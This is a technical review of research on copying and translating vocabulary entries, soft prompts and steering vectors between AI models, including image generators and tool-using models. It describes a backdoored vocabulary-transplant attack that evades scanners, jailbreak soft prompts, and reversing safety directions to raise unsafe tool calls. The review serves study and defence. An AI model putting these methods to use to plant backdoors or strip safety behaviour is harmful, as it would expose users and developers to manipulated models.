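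Vocabulary entries can go untrained when developers build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. Borrowing a tokenizer makes this mismatch more likely. Two models with the same vocabulary may both lack training on the same entry, but they needn't respond to it in the same way, because their random vectors for it will usually be unrelated. A developer can compare the vocabulary with the training data before training and drop unused entries, or can have the tokenizer split those strings into smaller pieces that the model has learned.

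### Moving a vocabulary into another model

When developers combine models that have different tokenizers, they need to add entries from the vocabulary of one model, the donor, to that of another, the base. Each new entry needs a vector that makes sense in the base, and tools such as mergekit can calculate these vectors without training. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in this procedure.

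The usual method relies on tokens that both vocabularies contain. It approximates the new token's donor vector as a weighted sum of the shared tokens' donor vectors d_j, then applies the same weights β_j to their vectors b_j in the base:

x_donor ≈ Σ β_j d_j,  x_base = Σ β_j b_j.

This works well if the two models arrange their tokens similarly, as related models often do. If they don't, an entry that does nothing in the donor can have a strong effect once it is moved to the base. For example, suppose two shared tokens both have the vector (1, 0) in the donor, but have (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the base. With weights 1 and −1, their sum is (0, 0) in the donor and (1, −1) in the base.

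Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker could plant such an entry deliberately. The altered donor behaves normally and scores as well as before on standard tests, but after the transplant the base keeps inserting a string of the attacker's choice into its answers. This could make the model useless or add an insult or hidden tag to otherwise readable text. The attacker needs no access to the base beyond its public weights.

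Tests covered all 20 ordered pairs of five small models, using three sets of prompts. In 10 pairs, the planted token appeared in at least half of the base's answers to at least one set, and in at most 5 percent of the donor's. In three more pairs, it appeared in at least 20 percent of the base's answers, with the same limit for the donor. The method worked better with Gemma-2-2B as the donor and a separate entry for each base. The token then appeared in over 99 percent of answers on average for 8 of 13 bases, from several developers, and in at most 3 percent of the donor's answers in any test. The method requires some shared tokens and a tool that uses the donor's entries without checking them, but no shared weights.

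Common repairs did not reliably remove the problem. Light fine-tuning suppressed the token mainly on prompts resembling the fine-tuning data, and the token still appeared in more than 87 percent of outputs on Wikipedia passages. Merging the model with a clean copy left the planted vector in place. Magikarp, a scanner for suspicious vocabulary entries, did not detect it in any of the 20 pairs.

Liu and colleagues recommend that developers quarantine or test imported entries before deployment. Developers have to test the base, because the donor looks normal. Counting how often each new token appears in a few hundred answers to varied prompts should catch the cases they report, though an attacker could aim for a lower rate. Developers can also import only the entries the combined model needs. Even a transplant with no malicious entries can do some damage. In one of their examples, it reduced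 the coherence of the base's answers from 0.999 to 0.778, on a scale where 1 is best.

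## Can a learned vector be copied unchanged into a system built on the same part?

Moving a vocabulary entry into another language model requires a calculation. But if two systems contain the same frozen part, a developer may be able to copy a learned vector between them unchanged, because both systems use the same coordinates inside that part and at its output. The rest of each system may still respond to the vector differently.

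### Image generators with the same text encoder

To stop image generators from drawing copyrighted cartoon characters, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Erase but Preserve*, learned a replacement, called an anchor, for each of 80 characters. They invented a word, gave it a vector and adjusted the vector until Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew a figure with roughly the character's outline but different details. When a prompt names the character, the system waits until the picture's layout has formed, then replaces the name's text vectors with the anchor's. LLaVA-1.5, used as a judge, recognized the character in 66.9 percent of pictures without the anchors and 6.0 percent with them.

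The researchers state that anchors learned on Stable Diffusion 1.4 also work in version 1.5, and that versions 2 and 2.1 can share anchors. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 contain the same frozen CLIP text encoder, so the encoder's output for an anchor is identical in both, and only the generator that receives it differs. The generators are also closely related, which makes these easy tests of copying. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 both continue training from the same earlier checkpoint, and version 2.1 is a fine-tuned version 2.

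| Generator | Length of text vectors | LLaVA-1.5 recognizes the character | BLIP-3 recognizes the character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 768 | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 768 | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 1,024 | 8.7% | 6.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1,024 | 7.7% | 5.3% |
| SDXL | 768 and 1,280 | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| Z-Image | 2,560 | 7.9% | 7.1% |

These results show that the method works on several generators, but they are weaker evidence that anchors can be copied. The researchers optimized SDXL's anchors in both of its text encoders together, and Z-Image must have needed its own anchors because no other generator in the table has vectors of the same length. They don't say which of the remaining rows use copied anchors. If version 1.5 used anchors from version 1.4, copying reduced performance by only one or two percentage points. A stricter test would compare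 copied anchors with anchors learned on version 1.5.

According to *Erase but Preserve*, an anchor will work in any generator whose text encoder has the same architecture and vector length. That condition is probably too weak, because separately trained encoders with the same design usually use different coordinates, and equal length only ensures that the software accepts the vector. The study doesn't test this condition, since the generators in each pair also share the encoder's weights. It also doesn't show whether an anchor works in an unrelated generator. Z-Image and FLUX.2 klein would be a good test, because different companies trained them on top of the same language model, Qwen3-4B.

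A safety measure can be copied in the same way. In *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) learned a direction that leads away from violence, nudity and other unsafe content, and added it to the text vectors of every prompt. For 4,703 prompts known to produce inappropriate pictures, two automatic classifiers flagged 40 percent of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures without the direction and 12 percent with it.

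The researchers then copied the direction, without retraining, into two systems that already had other protections. ESD fine-tunes the generator to forget unsafe concepts, while SLD changes how the generator removes noise but leaves its weights alone. The share of flagged pictures fell from 18 to 3 percent with ESD and from 19 to 6 percent with SLD. These reductions of 83 and 68 percent compare with 70 percent on the original model, so the direction lost little or no effectiveness. Only the ESD result tests the direction on a generator with changed weights.

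The vector couldn't be copied directly into SDXL, even though one of SDXL's two text encoders is the CLIP model from Stable Diffusion 1.4. SDXL's generator takes the joined outputs of both encoders, which makes 2,048 numbers per token instead of 768. Li, Chen and colleagues therefore changed the vector's shape and retrained it, after which flagged pictures fell from 42 to 16 percent.

### Equal length, different coordinates

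Gupta and colleagues tested whether equal vector length is enough for a learned vector to work in another language model. They sorted eight open models into three groups by vector length (2,048, 4,096 and 5,120 numbers). The middle group contained a Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen model. They optimized a soft prompt of 80 vectors to make one model comply with harmful requests, then put the same prompt in front of requests to the other models in the first model's group. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how harmful and useful they were.

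Across five attempts per model, some soft prompts barely worked on their source model, so those attempts can't be used to judge transfer. But the soft prompts that worked well on their source model had almost no effect on the other models.

The 13 related Llama models in the second experiment were the original and copies saved every 200 steps, up to step 800, as it was fine-tuned separately on three datasets. Soft prompts transferred even between versions fine-tuned on different datasets, and many worked as well on the new version as on the one they were trained on.

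To explain the difference, the researchers ran 100 texts through each model and compared the internal vectors. If text i has the vector aᵢ in one model and bᵢ in the other, the average cosine similarity over n texts is

AvgCosine = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ · bᵢ) / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bᵢ‖).

CKA first compares the texts with each other inside each model. Let K be the table of all products aᵢ · aⱼ and L the table of all products bᵢ · bⱼ. Then

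CKA = Tr(KL) / √(Tr(KK) Tr(LL)),

where Tr adds up the entries on a table's diagonal. This is 1 when the two tables are proportional.

Suppose two texts have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) in model A, and (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in model B. Each text's vector in A is perpendicular to its vector in B, so the average cosine is 0. But within each model the two texts' vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, so K and L are identical and CKA is 1.

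| Models compared | Average cosine | CKA | Copied soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one Llama model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 | worked consistently |
| Independent models of equal vector length | below 0.05 | about 0.4 to 0.99 | almost always failed |

A CKA of 0.99 appears in both rows, and it may not even show that two models arrange texts alike. The formula omits the step that gives centered kernel alignment its name, subtracting the average vector first. A language model's vectors often share a large component, whatever the text. If so, the entries of K are all nearly equal, as are those of L, and CKA is close to 1 for almost any pair of models.

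Cosine similarity separates the two groups perfectly, but no pair scored between 0.05 and 0.9, so a developer can't use these results to predict what would happen at 0.5. All the high-scoring pairs also descend from one model, so they share much more than the directions of their vectors.

### From a base model to its fine-tuned versions

Companies that release a language model usually publish a base version, which only continues text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow instructions. Other developers then fine-tune one or the other. If a steering vector still works after such training, developers could make it for one model and use it in the whole family.

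Early results were encouraging. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a vector, made using only English data, that changes the persona of Llama-2-7b-chat. The same vector also worked on Vicuna-7b, another fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and on a version of the chat model that other developers had adapted to Chinese.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a vector's benefit remains after copying. They froze a model's weights and trained one added vector at each layer, with a reward for correct answers to mathematics problems. Then they copied all the vectors into a related model. In the table below, 1 means the copied vectors help the receiving model as much as vectors trained on it, 0 means no gain and a negative number means harm. The "math" versions are Qwen models that Alibaba trained further on mathematical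 text.

| Vectors copied from and to | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruct to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base to math | 0.36 | 0.32 | n/a |
| Math to base | 0.32 | 0.74 | n/a |
| Instruct to math | 0.21 | 0.05 | n/a |
| Math to instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | n/a |

Most copied vectors helped, but few worked nearly as well as the receiving model's own vectors. On average, copying from a base model to an instruct model worked about twice as well as the reverse. Cosine similarity and CKA can't explain this difference because they give the same value in both directions. Perhaps vectors trained on an instruct model rely on behaviors the base model hasn't learned, while the instruct model retains most of what the base model learned.

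The scores also depend on how much each model gains from its own vectors, so a model that gains little from them can reach a high score with a small improvement. Some of the benefit may also have little to do with reasoning. When Sinii and colleagues trained a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it mainly made the model begin its answer with the word "To". Adding that word to the prompt gave about three quarters of the same improvement. Related models probably convert their last-layer vectors into words in nearly the same way, so this kind of effect should be easy to copy.

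*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) found better transfer from instruct models to base models. Its vectors represent instructions about the form of an answer, and those computed on instruct models steered the base models more effectively than the base models' own vectors did. For instance, a conciseness vector from the instruct version of Gemma 9B shortened the base version's answers, and shortened them further when applied at higher strength. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A base model follows instructions poorly, so a vector computed from its own activations is probably easy to beat. Sinii's group compared each copied vector with one trained to improve the receiving model, which is a much higher standard.

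### How much further training a vector survives

In the table, copies between the base model and its direct descendants kept 0.50 of the gain on average, while copies between the instruct and math versions kept 0.06. Those two versions each descend from the base model, so two separate rounds of training lie between them. Vectors seem to transfer less when more training separates the models, as one would expect. This evidence is rough, because the second average comes from only four values and the rounds of training differ in kind as well as in amount.

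Gupta's group found no such decline over 800 steps. The versions drifted apart only slightly, though more when they were trained on different datasets. This was light training compared with what turns a base model into a commercial chatbot, so the result doesn't show how much training it would take for soft prompts to stop working. The jailbreak images that Schaeffer's group tested on near-copies of one VLM did gradually become less effective as training continued, but those images had to pass through a projector that was also changing.

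A more informative experiment would save many checkpoints during one long fine-tuning run and test the same vector on each. For safety vectors, it should also measure side effects, because the mathematics vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the instruct version worse at mathematics. Copying a safety vector into a fine-tuned model without testing it could similarly make the model less safe.

### From a language model to the VLM built on it

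Developers often train a VLM's language model further on images and text. Gan, Fu and colleagues tested whether vectors from the original language model still work after this training (*Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2025). They took vectors from two sizes of Gemma 2 and from Llama 3.1 8B, and added them to PaliGemma2-3B, PaliGemma2-10B and Idefics3-8B, the VLMs built on those models.

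In a first demonstration, they showed PaliGemma2-10B a yellow-orange image and added Gemma 2's direction for "red", which had been learned entirely from text, to the vectors at the image's positions. As they increased the strength, the model's most likely answer about the colour changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red.

They then tried to make the VLMs better at spatial relations and counting. To get a vector for each concept, they averaged the language model's activations on words that express it, such as words for positions, and subtracted the average for other words in the same sentences. With the vector added at both text and image positions, accuracy on questions about spatial relations rose from 76.0 to 81.3 percent for PaliGemma2-3B, from 79.3 to 83.3 percent for PaliGemma2-10B and from 73.3 to 80.7 percent for Idefics3. Counting improved by less than 3 points in each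 model. Each test had only 150 questions, so two more correct answers raise accuracy by 1.3 points.

On five other datasets, the vectors improved accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.0 for the best prompts the researchers could find. The gains varied widely. Idefics3's accuracy rose from 59.8 to 94.0 percent on counting simple shapes in computer-made scenes, but fell from 62.2 to 61.9 percent on one test of spatial relations.

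The researchers copied the direction unchanged but chose the layer and strength for each VLM by trying many combinations on 500 to 600 practice questions per task. A developer who reuses a vector this way saves the work of finding the direction but still needs examples from the new system. Gan and colleagues did not compare the copies with vectors computed on the VLMs themselves, leaving that for future work, so it isn't clear how much of the possible benefit the copies delivered.

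### One vector for text and pictures

Unlike VLMs, some newer models generate both text and pictures with the same weights, as one sequence of tokens. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested whether one vector can steer both kinds of output in three such models: UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid. For each of eight concepts, they made 100 pairs of short texts that differed only in that concept, such as a happy and a sad person, and 100 similar pairs of pictures. They then averaged the difference in activations between the two halves of each pair, across the text pairs to get a text vector and across the picture pairs to get a picture vector.

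The vectors did work across text and pictures. In UniAR's middle layers, text vectors had on average 84 percent as much effect on pictures as picture vectors did, and picture vectors had 74 percent as much effect on text as text vectors did. An AI judge decided whether each steered output showed more of the concept than the unsteered one, and agreed moderately well with human raters. Even a vector for formal rather than colloquial language visibly affected pictures by making people's clothes more formal.

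In Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors often steered pictures better than picture vectors did. Zeng and colleagues think this is mostly because these two models' picture vectors were weak. How well a vector carried over also depended on the concept. Emotion carried over well in both directions. Size carried over well from text to pictures but poorly from pictures to text, and left versus right hardly carried over at all.

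Here the vector is copied within one model, not between two systems that share a part. The same weights process text and image tokens, so the coordinates match by construction. The transfer could still fail, because a model could use different directions for text and images. Zeng's group reports that an earlier study of BAGEL, which has separate weights for generating text and images, found transfer only from text to images.

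UniAR keeps text and pictures apart in one sense, because the average vector for happy pictures was more than ten times closer to the average for sad pictures than to the average for happy sentences. But the direction from sad to happy was similar in both, with a cosine of 0.47, while random directions would give a cosine within 0.03 of 0. A steering vector can therefore work in a region of the model far from where the researchers found it, as long as the change it represents points the same way there.

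Text and picture vectors for a concept tended to carry over better when their directions were more similar, but the link was only moderate (a rank correlation of 0.38 across all models, layers and concepts, excluding left versus right). In the clearest exception, Emu3.5, text vectors steered pictures well even though they were nearly perpendicular to the picture vectors for every concept except colour. This doesn't contradict the soft-prompt results, because the cosine here compares two steering vectors inside one model, while Gupta's compares two models' vectors for the same texts. But it makes a low cosine between two steering vectors a poor reason to rule out a copy without trying it.

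Zeng's group suggests that a safety intervention found in text should automatically extend to what a unified model does with images. This remains to be tested, because the group's eight concepts were everyday ones such as age, colour and cleanness. Transfer failed almost completely for left versus right in models that share all their weights between text and pictures, so a developer would need to check each safety vector on pictures separately.

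## Can a learned vector be translated into a model that shares no part?

A vector copied unchanged into an independently trained model usually does almost nothing, because the two models use different coordinates. If those coordinates differ mainly by a rotation or some other simple change, a developer might estimate the change from examples and use it to convert the vector. The developer could then adapt one safety vector to many models that share no weights.

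### How translation works

Poppi and colleagues start with the safety direction v described earlier, an average difference between safe and unsafe prompts in a language model. They then run the same harmless texts through this source model and through the text encoder of an image generator, the target. They used 27,000 texts, a mixture of encyclopedia passages and photo captions. Let sⱼ and tⱼ be the two models' vectors for text j, averaged over its tokens, after subtracting each model's overall mean. The researchers look for the matrix W that best turns one set of vectors into the other:

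W minimizes Σⱼ ‖Wsⱼ − tⱼ‖² + λ‖W‖².

The λ term keeps the entries of W small, which makes the fit less sensitive to noise. This is called ridge regression. They then send v through the map, set its length and add it to the target's vectors:

v′ = β‖v‖ · Wv / ‖Wv‖,

h′ = h + αv′.

Here β is the median length of the tⱼ divided by the median length of the sⱼ, and α sets the strength. The subtracted means don't matter at this stage because v is a difference between two vectors, so any constant offset cancels out.

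Suppose, for example, that four harmless texts have the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the source, and (0, 2), (0, −2), (−2, 0) and (2, 0) in the target. Each target vector is the source vector turned by 90 degrees and doubled in length, so β = 2. The safety direction v = (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5. Turning it by 90 degrees gives (−0.4, 0.3), and setting its length to 2 × 0.5 = 1 gives v′ = (−0.8, 0.6). With α = 3, the developer adds (−2.4, 1.8). Copying v unchanged would not have moved the target along v′ at all, because the two are at right angles.

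The researchers fit the map without running any unsafe text through the target. This is convenient for a developer who can't or doesn't want to collect such text. But harmless texts show how the two models correspond only along the directions in which those texts differ from each other, so the map contains little or no information about any part of v that points elsewhere.

### Between sizes of one model family

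An early version of the idea used word vectors instead of whole texts. Han, Xu and colleagues (*Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, 2023) learned a matrix S that made GPT2-large less toxic by changing each output word vector e to e + εSe. To move S to another model, they fitted a map H from that model's word vectors to GPT2-large's and used HᵀSH in place of S. They scored toxicity from 0 to 1, taking the most toxic of 25 continuations of each prompt and averaging over prompts. On the smallest GPT-2, the translated matrix worked nearly as well as one trained directly on that model, lowering the score from 0.527 to 0.307, compared with 0.296 for the directly trained matrix. It was clearly less effective on GPT2-medium, where it reached about 0.31, compared with 0.215 for that model's own matrix.

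Lee and colleagues used output word vectors to translate steering vectors. They fitted a least-squares map between the vectors of 100,000 tokens in two models from the same family, so they didn't have to run any text through either model. They then applied this map to steering vectors from the models' inner layers. Their explanation for why a map of the models' outputs should work on inner layers is that each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total, so a shift made early on can survive until the model compares that total with the word vectors.

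Vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a preference for short-term rewards, were translated from the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 to the 8-billion-parameter version. In most cases, they had similar effects to the larger model's own vectors. The test was fairly easy, because the model only had to choose between two answers to each question. Translated vectors also reduced toxicity in GPT-2 models about as well as native ones in most cases.

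This shortcut requires a shared tokenizer, since the map pairs each token with itself. Whether it works may also depend on the model family. Lee and colleagues compared how tokens are arranged relative to each other and found close agreement among most models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, but not among the Gemma 2 models. They didn't report steering tests on Gemma 2, so their results don't show whether translation fails when the arrangements differ.

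### Unsafe tool calls

*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) tested translation on language models that can call software tools, for instance to filter job applicants or change system settings. Such a model can refuse a harmful request in words and still propose the harmful call, so the researchers counted the calls.

For each of three small models, the researchers computed a direction from its activations just before it answered 35 harmful requests in five languages, giving more weight to requests that more often led to unsafe calls. They then translated the direction into a larger model of the same family, using a map fitted on 1,024 harmless inputs. Subtracting the translated direction should reduce unsafe calls, and adding it should increase them. They tested subtraction with neutral instructions and addition with instructions to refuse harmful requests, so the starting rates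 below differ.

| Source and target | Unsafe calls, direction subtracted | Unsafe calls, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3, 8B to 14B | 18.6% to 10.9% | 0.8% to 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 48.4% to 13.0% | 4.4% to 31.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B to 27B | not tested | 0% to 76.0% |

The larger Qwen model made almost no unsafe calls under neutral instructions, so there was little to reduce. Subtracting the direction from the other two models hardly changed their accuracy on ordinary tool-use tasks.

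The reduction in Llama is large, but its exact size is uncertain. An AI judge classified the calls as safe or unsafe, and with other judges the reduction ranged from 12 to 39 percentage points. Two of the judges gave different labels to 59 percent of the calls in question, and the researchers had no human ratings to show which labels were correct.

A control experiment also raises doubts about what the direction represents. Random directions changed the larger models' rates of unsafe calls by less than 2 points. But when the researchers shuffled the labels that said which requests had led to unsafe calls, the resulting direction raised the rate in the larger Llama by 46.5 points, compared with 27.5 for the real one. A shuffled direction is still a mixture of activations from harmful requests, so perhaps many directions in that region of activation space weaken refusal. If so, the increase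 in Llama isn't good evidence that translation preserved the vector's specific meaning.

The map's quality poorly predicted the result. The map for Llama left about 60 percent of the variation in the target's activations unexplained, the worst fit of the three, yet Llama had the largest reduction. For Qwen, the map discarded about three quarters of the direction's squared length, because that part lay outside the 256 main directions in which the harmless inputs varied. The remaining quarter still raised unsafe calls from 0 to 76 percent.

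Directions translated from the smaller model were not consistently better than native directions, which were computed on the larger model itself. When added, the native direction had more effect in Ministral (7.4 points against 3.6) and in Llama (76.8 against 27.5, though at twice the strength). In Qwen, the native direction added less than 1 point and the translated one added 76. The larger Qwen model rarely misbehaved, so its answers probably contained too few unsafe calls to estimate a good direction.

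Bonás and colleagues also tested transfer across numerical precision and language, but within a single model, so they needed no map between models. Directions based on the behaviour of a compressed 4-bit copy worked about as well in the full model as directions based on the full model's own behaviour. In the smaller Llama, a direction from five languages reduced unsafe calls in a sixth, Arabic, by 22 points, although this test had only 11 scenarios. Transfer between languages was uneven. Directions from other languages reduced unsafe calls in Hindi by 5 points on average, compared with 40 points for Hindi's own direction. A safety vector may therefore not work in every language, even when it stays in the same model.

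### Detecting a property and controlling it

Models from different families have different tokenizers, designs and developers. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, translated vectors between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B in every combination. They compared using the vectors for steering with using them as probes, which compute the score w · h to detect whether a property such as truthfulness is present.

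The best detector isn't always a good steering vector. Suppose true and false statements differ on average by (1, 1), but both kinds have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The best linear detector points along (0.01, 1), since the first coordinate is mostly noise. But moving the model from the average false statement to the average true one requires changing both coordinates. In the three models, the best truthfulness detector had only 21 to 64 percent as much steering effect as the difference between the two averages, when both disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

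Detectors and steering vectors also need different maps. A steering vector is a displacement, so it goes forward through the map from source to target. A detector has to give the same score in the new model. If M is the map from the target back to the source, then s ≈ Mt, leaving out constants, and

w · s ≈ w · (Mt) = (Mᵀw) · t,

so the translated detector is Mᵀw. For example, if the target stores everything at twice the source's scale, a steering vector has to double in length and a detector has to shrink by half.

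Sadeghi and Becker fitted the maps on 12,800 pieces of neutral text and tested them on truthfulness and sentiment. Translated detectors kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance accuracy of the target's own detectors. Translated steering vectors kept 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the target's own vectors, and did worse than the detectors in 11 of 12 comparisons.

The difference between translated detectors and steering vectors is less certain than these figures suggest. The target's own detectors were almost perfect, which leaves little room for a translated one to look bad. On a scale that corrects for this, translated detectors kept 65 to 79 percent and did better than the steering vectors in 9 of 12 comparisons, but 9 of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance. Still, a third property showed the same pattern. Translated detectors for questions a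 model can't answer kept 89 to 96 percent of their accuracy, while steering vectors that made a model admit ignorance kept 30 to 79 percent of their effect.

Some of the steering loss may come from the maps, which explained 48 to 70 percent of the variation on neutral text but only 13 to 47 percent on text about truthfulness and sentiment. A developer might get better results with harmless texts closer to the vector's subject. For now, developers can expect a safety vector translated into an unrelated model to work more reliably as a monitor than as a control. It could detect unsafe requests well and still be weak at preventing unsafe answers.

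### From language models to image generators

Poppi and colleagues tested the most distant transfers, moving safety directions from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B into four image generators and a video generator. They gave the image generators the same 4,703 test prompts as in the earlier Stable Diffusion experiment and counted the pictures that at least one of two automatic detectors flagged.

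The table gives the share of flagged pictures when the source was Llama. Brackets give FID scores for harmless prompts. FID measures how much the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of a reference set, and lower is better. The native direction comes from running safe and unsafe prompts through the target's own text encoder.

| Vector added | FLUX.1 schnell | FLUX.1 dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
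|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% (29.2) | 28.6% (34.5) | 38.4% (31.5) | 30.4% (31.7) |
| Native direction | 8.5% (35.3) | 9.6% (43.5) | 16.3% (34.6) | 9.1% (42.1) |
| Translated, ridge map | 11.0% (35.5) | 12.4% (42.4) | 17.1% (33.9) | 10.5% (42.2) |
| Translated, rotation only | 3.8% (34.4) | 3.5% (49.1) | 8.7% (43.1) | 0.2% (73.5) |
| Random direction | 28.1% (31.8) | 29.9% (36.6) | 22.2% (42.1) | 17.1% (45.8) |

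With the ridge map, the translated direction came within 3 percentage points of the native one on every generator and reduced image quality by almost the same amount. That is a strong result for a method that fits the map without any unsafe text. Replacing the matrix with a small neural network did no better, so a linear map seems to be enough.

Restricting the map to a rotation (with reflections allowed) reduced flagged pictures further, often below the native rate. But in three of the four generators it also damaged the pictures more, most severely in Z-Image-Turbo, where FID more than doubled. The rotation therefore seems mainly to have strengthened the steering. FLUX.1 schnell may be an exception, because the rotation gave fewer flagged pictures and slightly better quality than the native direction. But on another set of 1,000 prompts, 7.6 percent of pictures were flagged with the rotation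 and 4.0 percent with the native direction.

Comparing the translated direction with a random one shows how much of the effect depends on the vector's meaning. In the two FLUX models, the random direction did almost nothing, so the translated direction must have carried information about safety. In Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, the random direction removed 42 to 44 percent of the flagged pictures, probably because it spoiled pictures in general. The translated direction removed more, and in Qwen-Image it did so with much less damage. But a developer who only counted flagged pictures would overestimate how much of the safety vector the translation had preserved.

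The choice of source also made some difference. With the ridge map, the Qwen source gave the lowest rates on Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, whose text encoders are Qwen models, and the highest rates on the FLUX models, which use T5-XXL. The gaps were at most about 4 points, so a source related to the target seems to help a little but not to be necessary.

Detectors flagged about 7 percent of videos from the generator Wan2.2 at the highest steering strength. Poppi and colleagues compare this with about 75 percent when they applied the vector in reverse, so the improvement over the unsteered generator is presumably smaller than this difference.

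These transfers also connect more similar networks than they appear to. The researchers changed only the vectors that the text encoder passes to the image generator, so the map connects two networks that read text. The experiment doesn't show that a language model and an image generator represent safety in similar ways. The researchers needed only harmless data to fit the map, but a developer would still need unsafe prompts to choose the vector's strength and check that it works. Bonás and colleagues likewise used harmful requests to choose the strength in each larger model.

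### When a good fit isn't enough

A map can closely reproduce another model's activations and still be useless to that model. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) translated activations from a language model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million, from the same family and with the same tokenizer. They wanted the larger model to answer a question using what the smaller one had computed about it. The translated vectors had an average cosine of 0.97 with the real ones.

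| What the larger model received | Answers containing the correct one |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the smaller model | 8.8% |
| Text written by the smaller model | 8.3% |
| Translated activations, added weakly | 9.3% |
| Translated activations in place of its own | 0.3% |
| The same, rescaled to the correct length | 0.8% |

Replacing the activations left the model almost unable to answer. Adding them at low strength made no clear difference. When Zhang and Xin ran the larger model's own activations through the same procedure, accuracy stayed at 8.8 percent, so the procedure itself did no damage.

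A cosine of 0.97 can be this harmful because two vectors of equal length with that cosine still differ by about 24 percent of their length. In Llama and Qwen, Sadeghi and Becker set their standard steering strength at about 10 percent of the activation's length, which was enough to change the model's answers noticeably. A map that looks excellent can therefore introduce errors larger than a deliberate steering change. When a developer only adds a translated vector, the model keeps its own activations and the error is limited to what was added. If that vector points partly in the wrong direction, the developer can often compensate by increasing its strength, but this causes more side effects.

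The experiment is better evidence of harm than of a lack of benefit, because the models were tiny and got fewer than one question in ten right, and even a written message from the smaller model didn't help. Zhang and Xin say their result doesn't rule out steering or other ways of transferring activations, but it does show that a developer can't judge a map by its fit alone.

Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, had more success with replacing activations, under favourable conditions. They ran the first layers of one language model, converted the activations with a trained network and passed them to the later layers of another. The models were Pythia, a transformer, and RWKV, which processes text recurrently, carrying forward a summary of fixed size. The researchers chose versions with the same tokenizer, number of layers and vector length, and both models had been trained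 on the same large text collection.

A combined model with 5 layers from Pythia and 27 from RWKV answered 62.2 percent of school science questions correctly, compared with 61.8 percent for RWKV alone and 65.3 percent for Pythia alone. No combination matched Pythia. The combined model did much worse than either original on Wikipedia text, which is unlike the instructions used to train the conversion. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was 45.0, compared with 11.3 and 16.2 for the original models. A simple linear map fitted on Wikipedia text reduced this to 21.7, so much of the damage came from training the conversion on too narrow a range of text. A safety vector translated with unsuitable texts might fail similarly.

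Kotama and colleagues also measured how much a constant component can inflate a similarity score, the problem raised earlier for CKA. The two models' converted vectors had a correlation of 0.965, but about 65 percent of their squared length came from a component that was the same for every token. With that component removed, the correlation was still 0.901. It fell to zero when they paired the tokens at random, so the models did correspond token by token. Even so, the conversion recovered only 56 to 59 percent of the variation in the other model's activations.

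### Are models converging?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. As Lee and colleagues summarize it, large models are converging on the same representations, whether they learn from text or images, because they learn from so much data. If this is right, translating vectors between models should be possible and should get easier as models improve.

The transfers from Llama to the unrelated text encoder in the FLUX models fit the hypothesis well, because the map was learned without information about safety. The rotation's success is especially informative. A rotation can't stretch or squeeze one model's arrangement of texts to match the other's, so the arrangements must already have been similar in the directions that mattered for the transfer.

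Convergence, unlike mere similarity, would require models to become more alike as they grow or improve, and these studies offer little evidence of that. When Poppi and colleagues replaced their source models with larger ones from the same families, directions from the larger Qwen worked about as well as those from the smaller one, while directions from the larger Llama and Mistral models reduced unsafe pictures less. The larger models did preserve image quality better, so the result isn't evidence against convergence either. Models trained on much the same text could also end up similar without approaching a universal representation.

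A working connection between two models is weak evidence that they represent the same information. Kotama and colleagues cite work by Smith and colleagues, who connected networks trained on different tasks, and even connected an image network to a birdsong network. A flexible enough connection can learn to produce whatever input the second network requires. This objection is weaker for maps fitted only on harmless text, because those maps never learn which outputs would count as a success.

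The results are easier to explain by partial similarity. Models' representations seem similar enough for some broad directions to work after a linear map, but not similar enough for one model to use another's activations without loss. These studies also don't show that a more intricate artifact would work after translation. None of them tested a jailbreak soft prompt, which may depend on an exact combination of dozens of vectors.

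### What carries a safety vector can carry a harmful one

The map does not distinguish between vectors meant to protect and vectors meant to harm. Anyone with a translated safety direction can reverse its sign, and the rise from 0 to 76 percent in the larger Qwen model shows how strong the effect can be.

To use a translated vector, an attacker would need control of the running model, and could then also compute a harmful direction on the target itself. Translation helps most when the target produces few examples of unsafe behaviour to learn from, because the attacker can study a smaller or less safe model instead. Safety training that makes unsafe behaviour rare doesn't by itself remove the direction that produces it.

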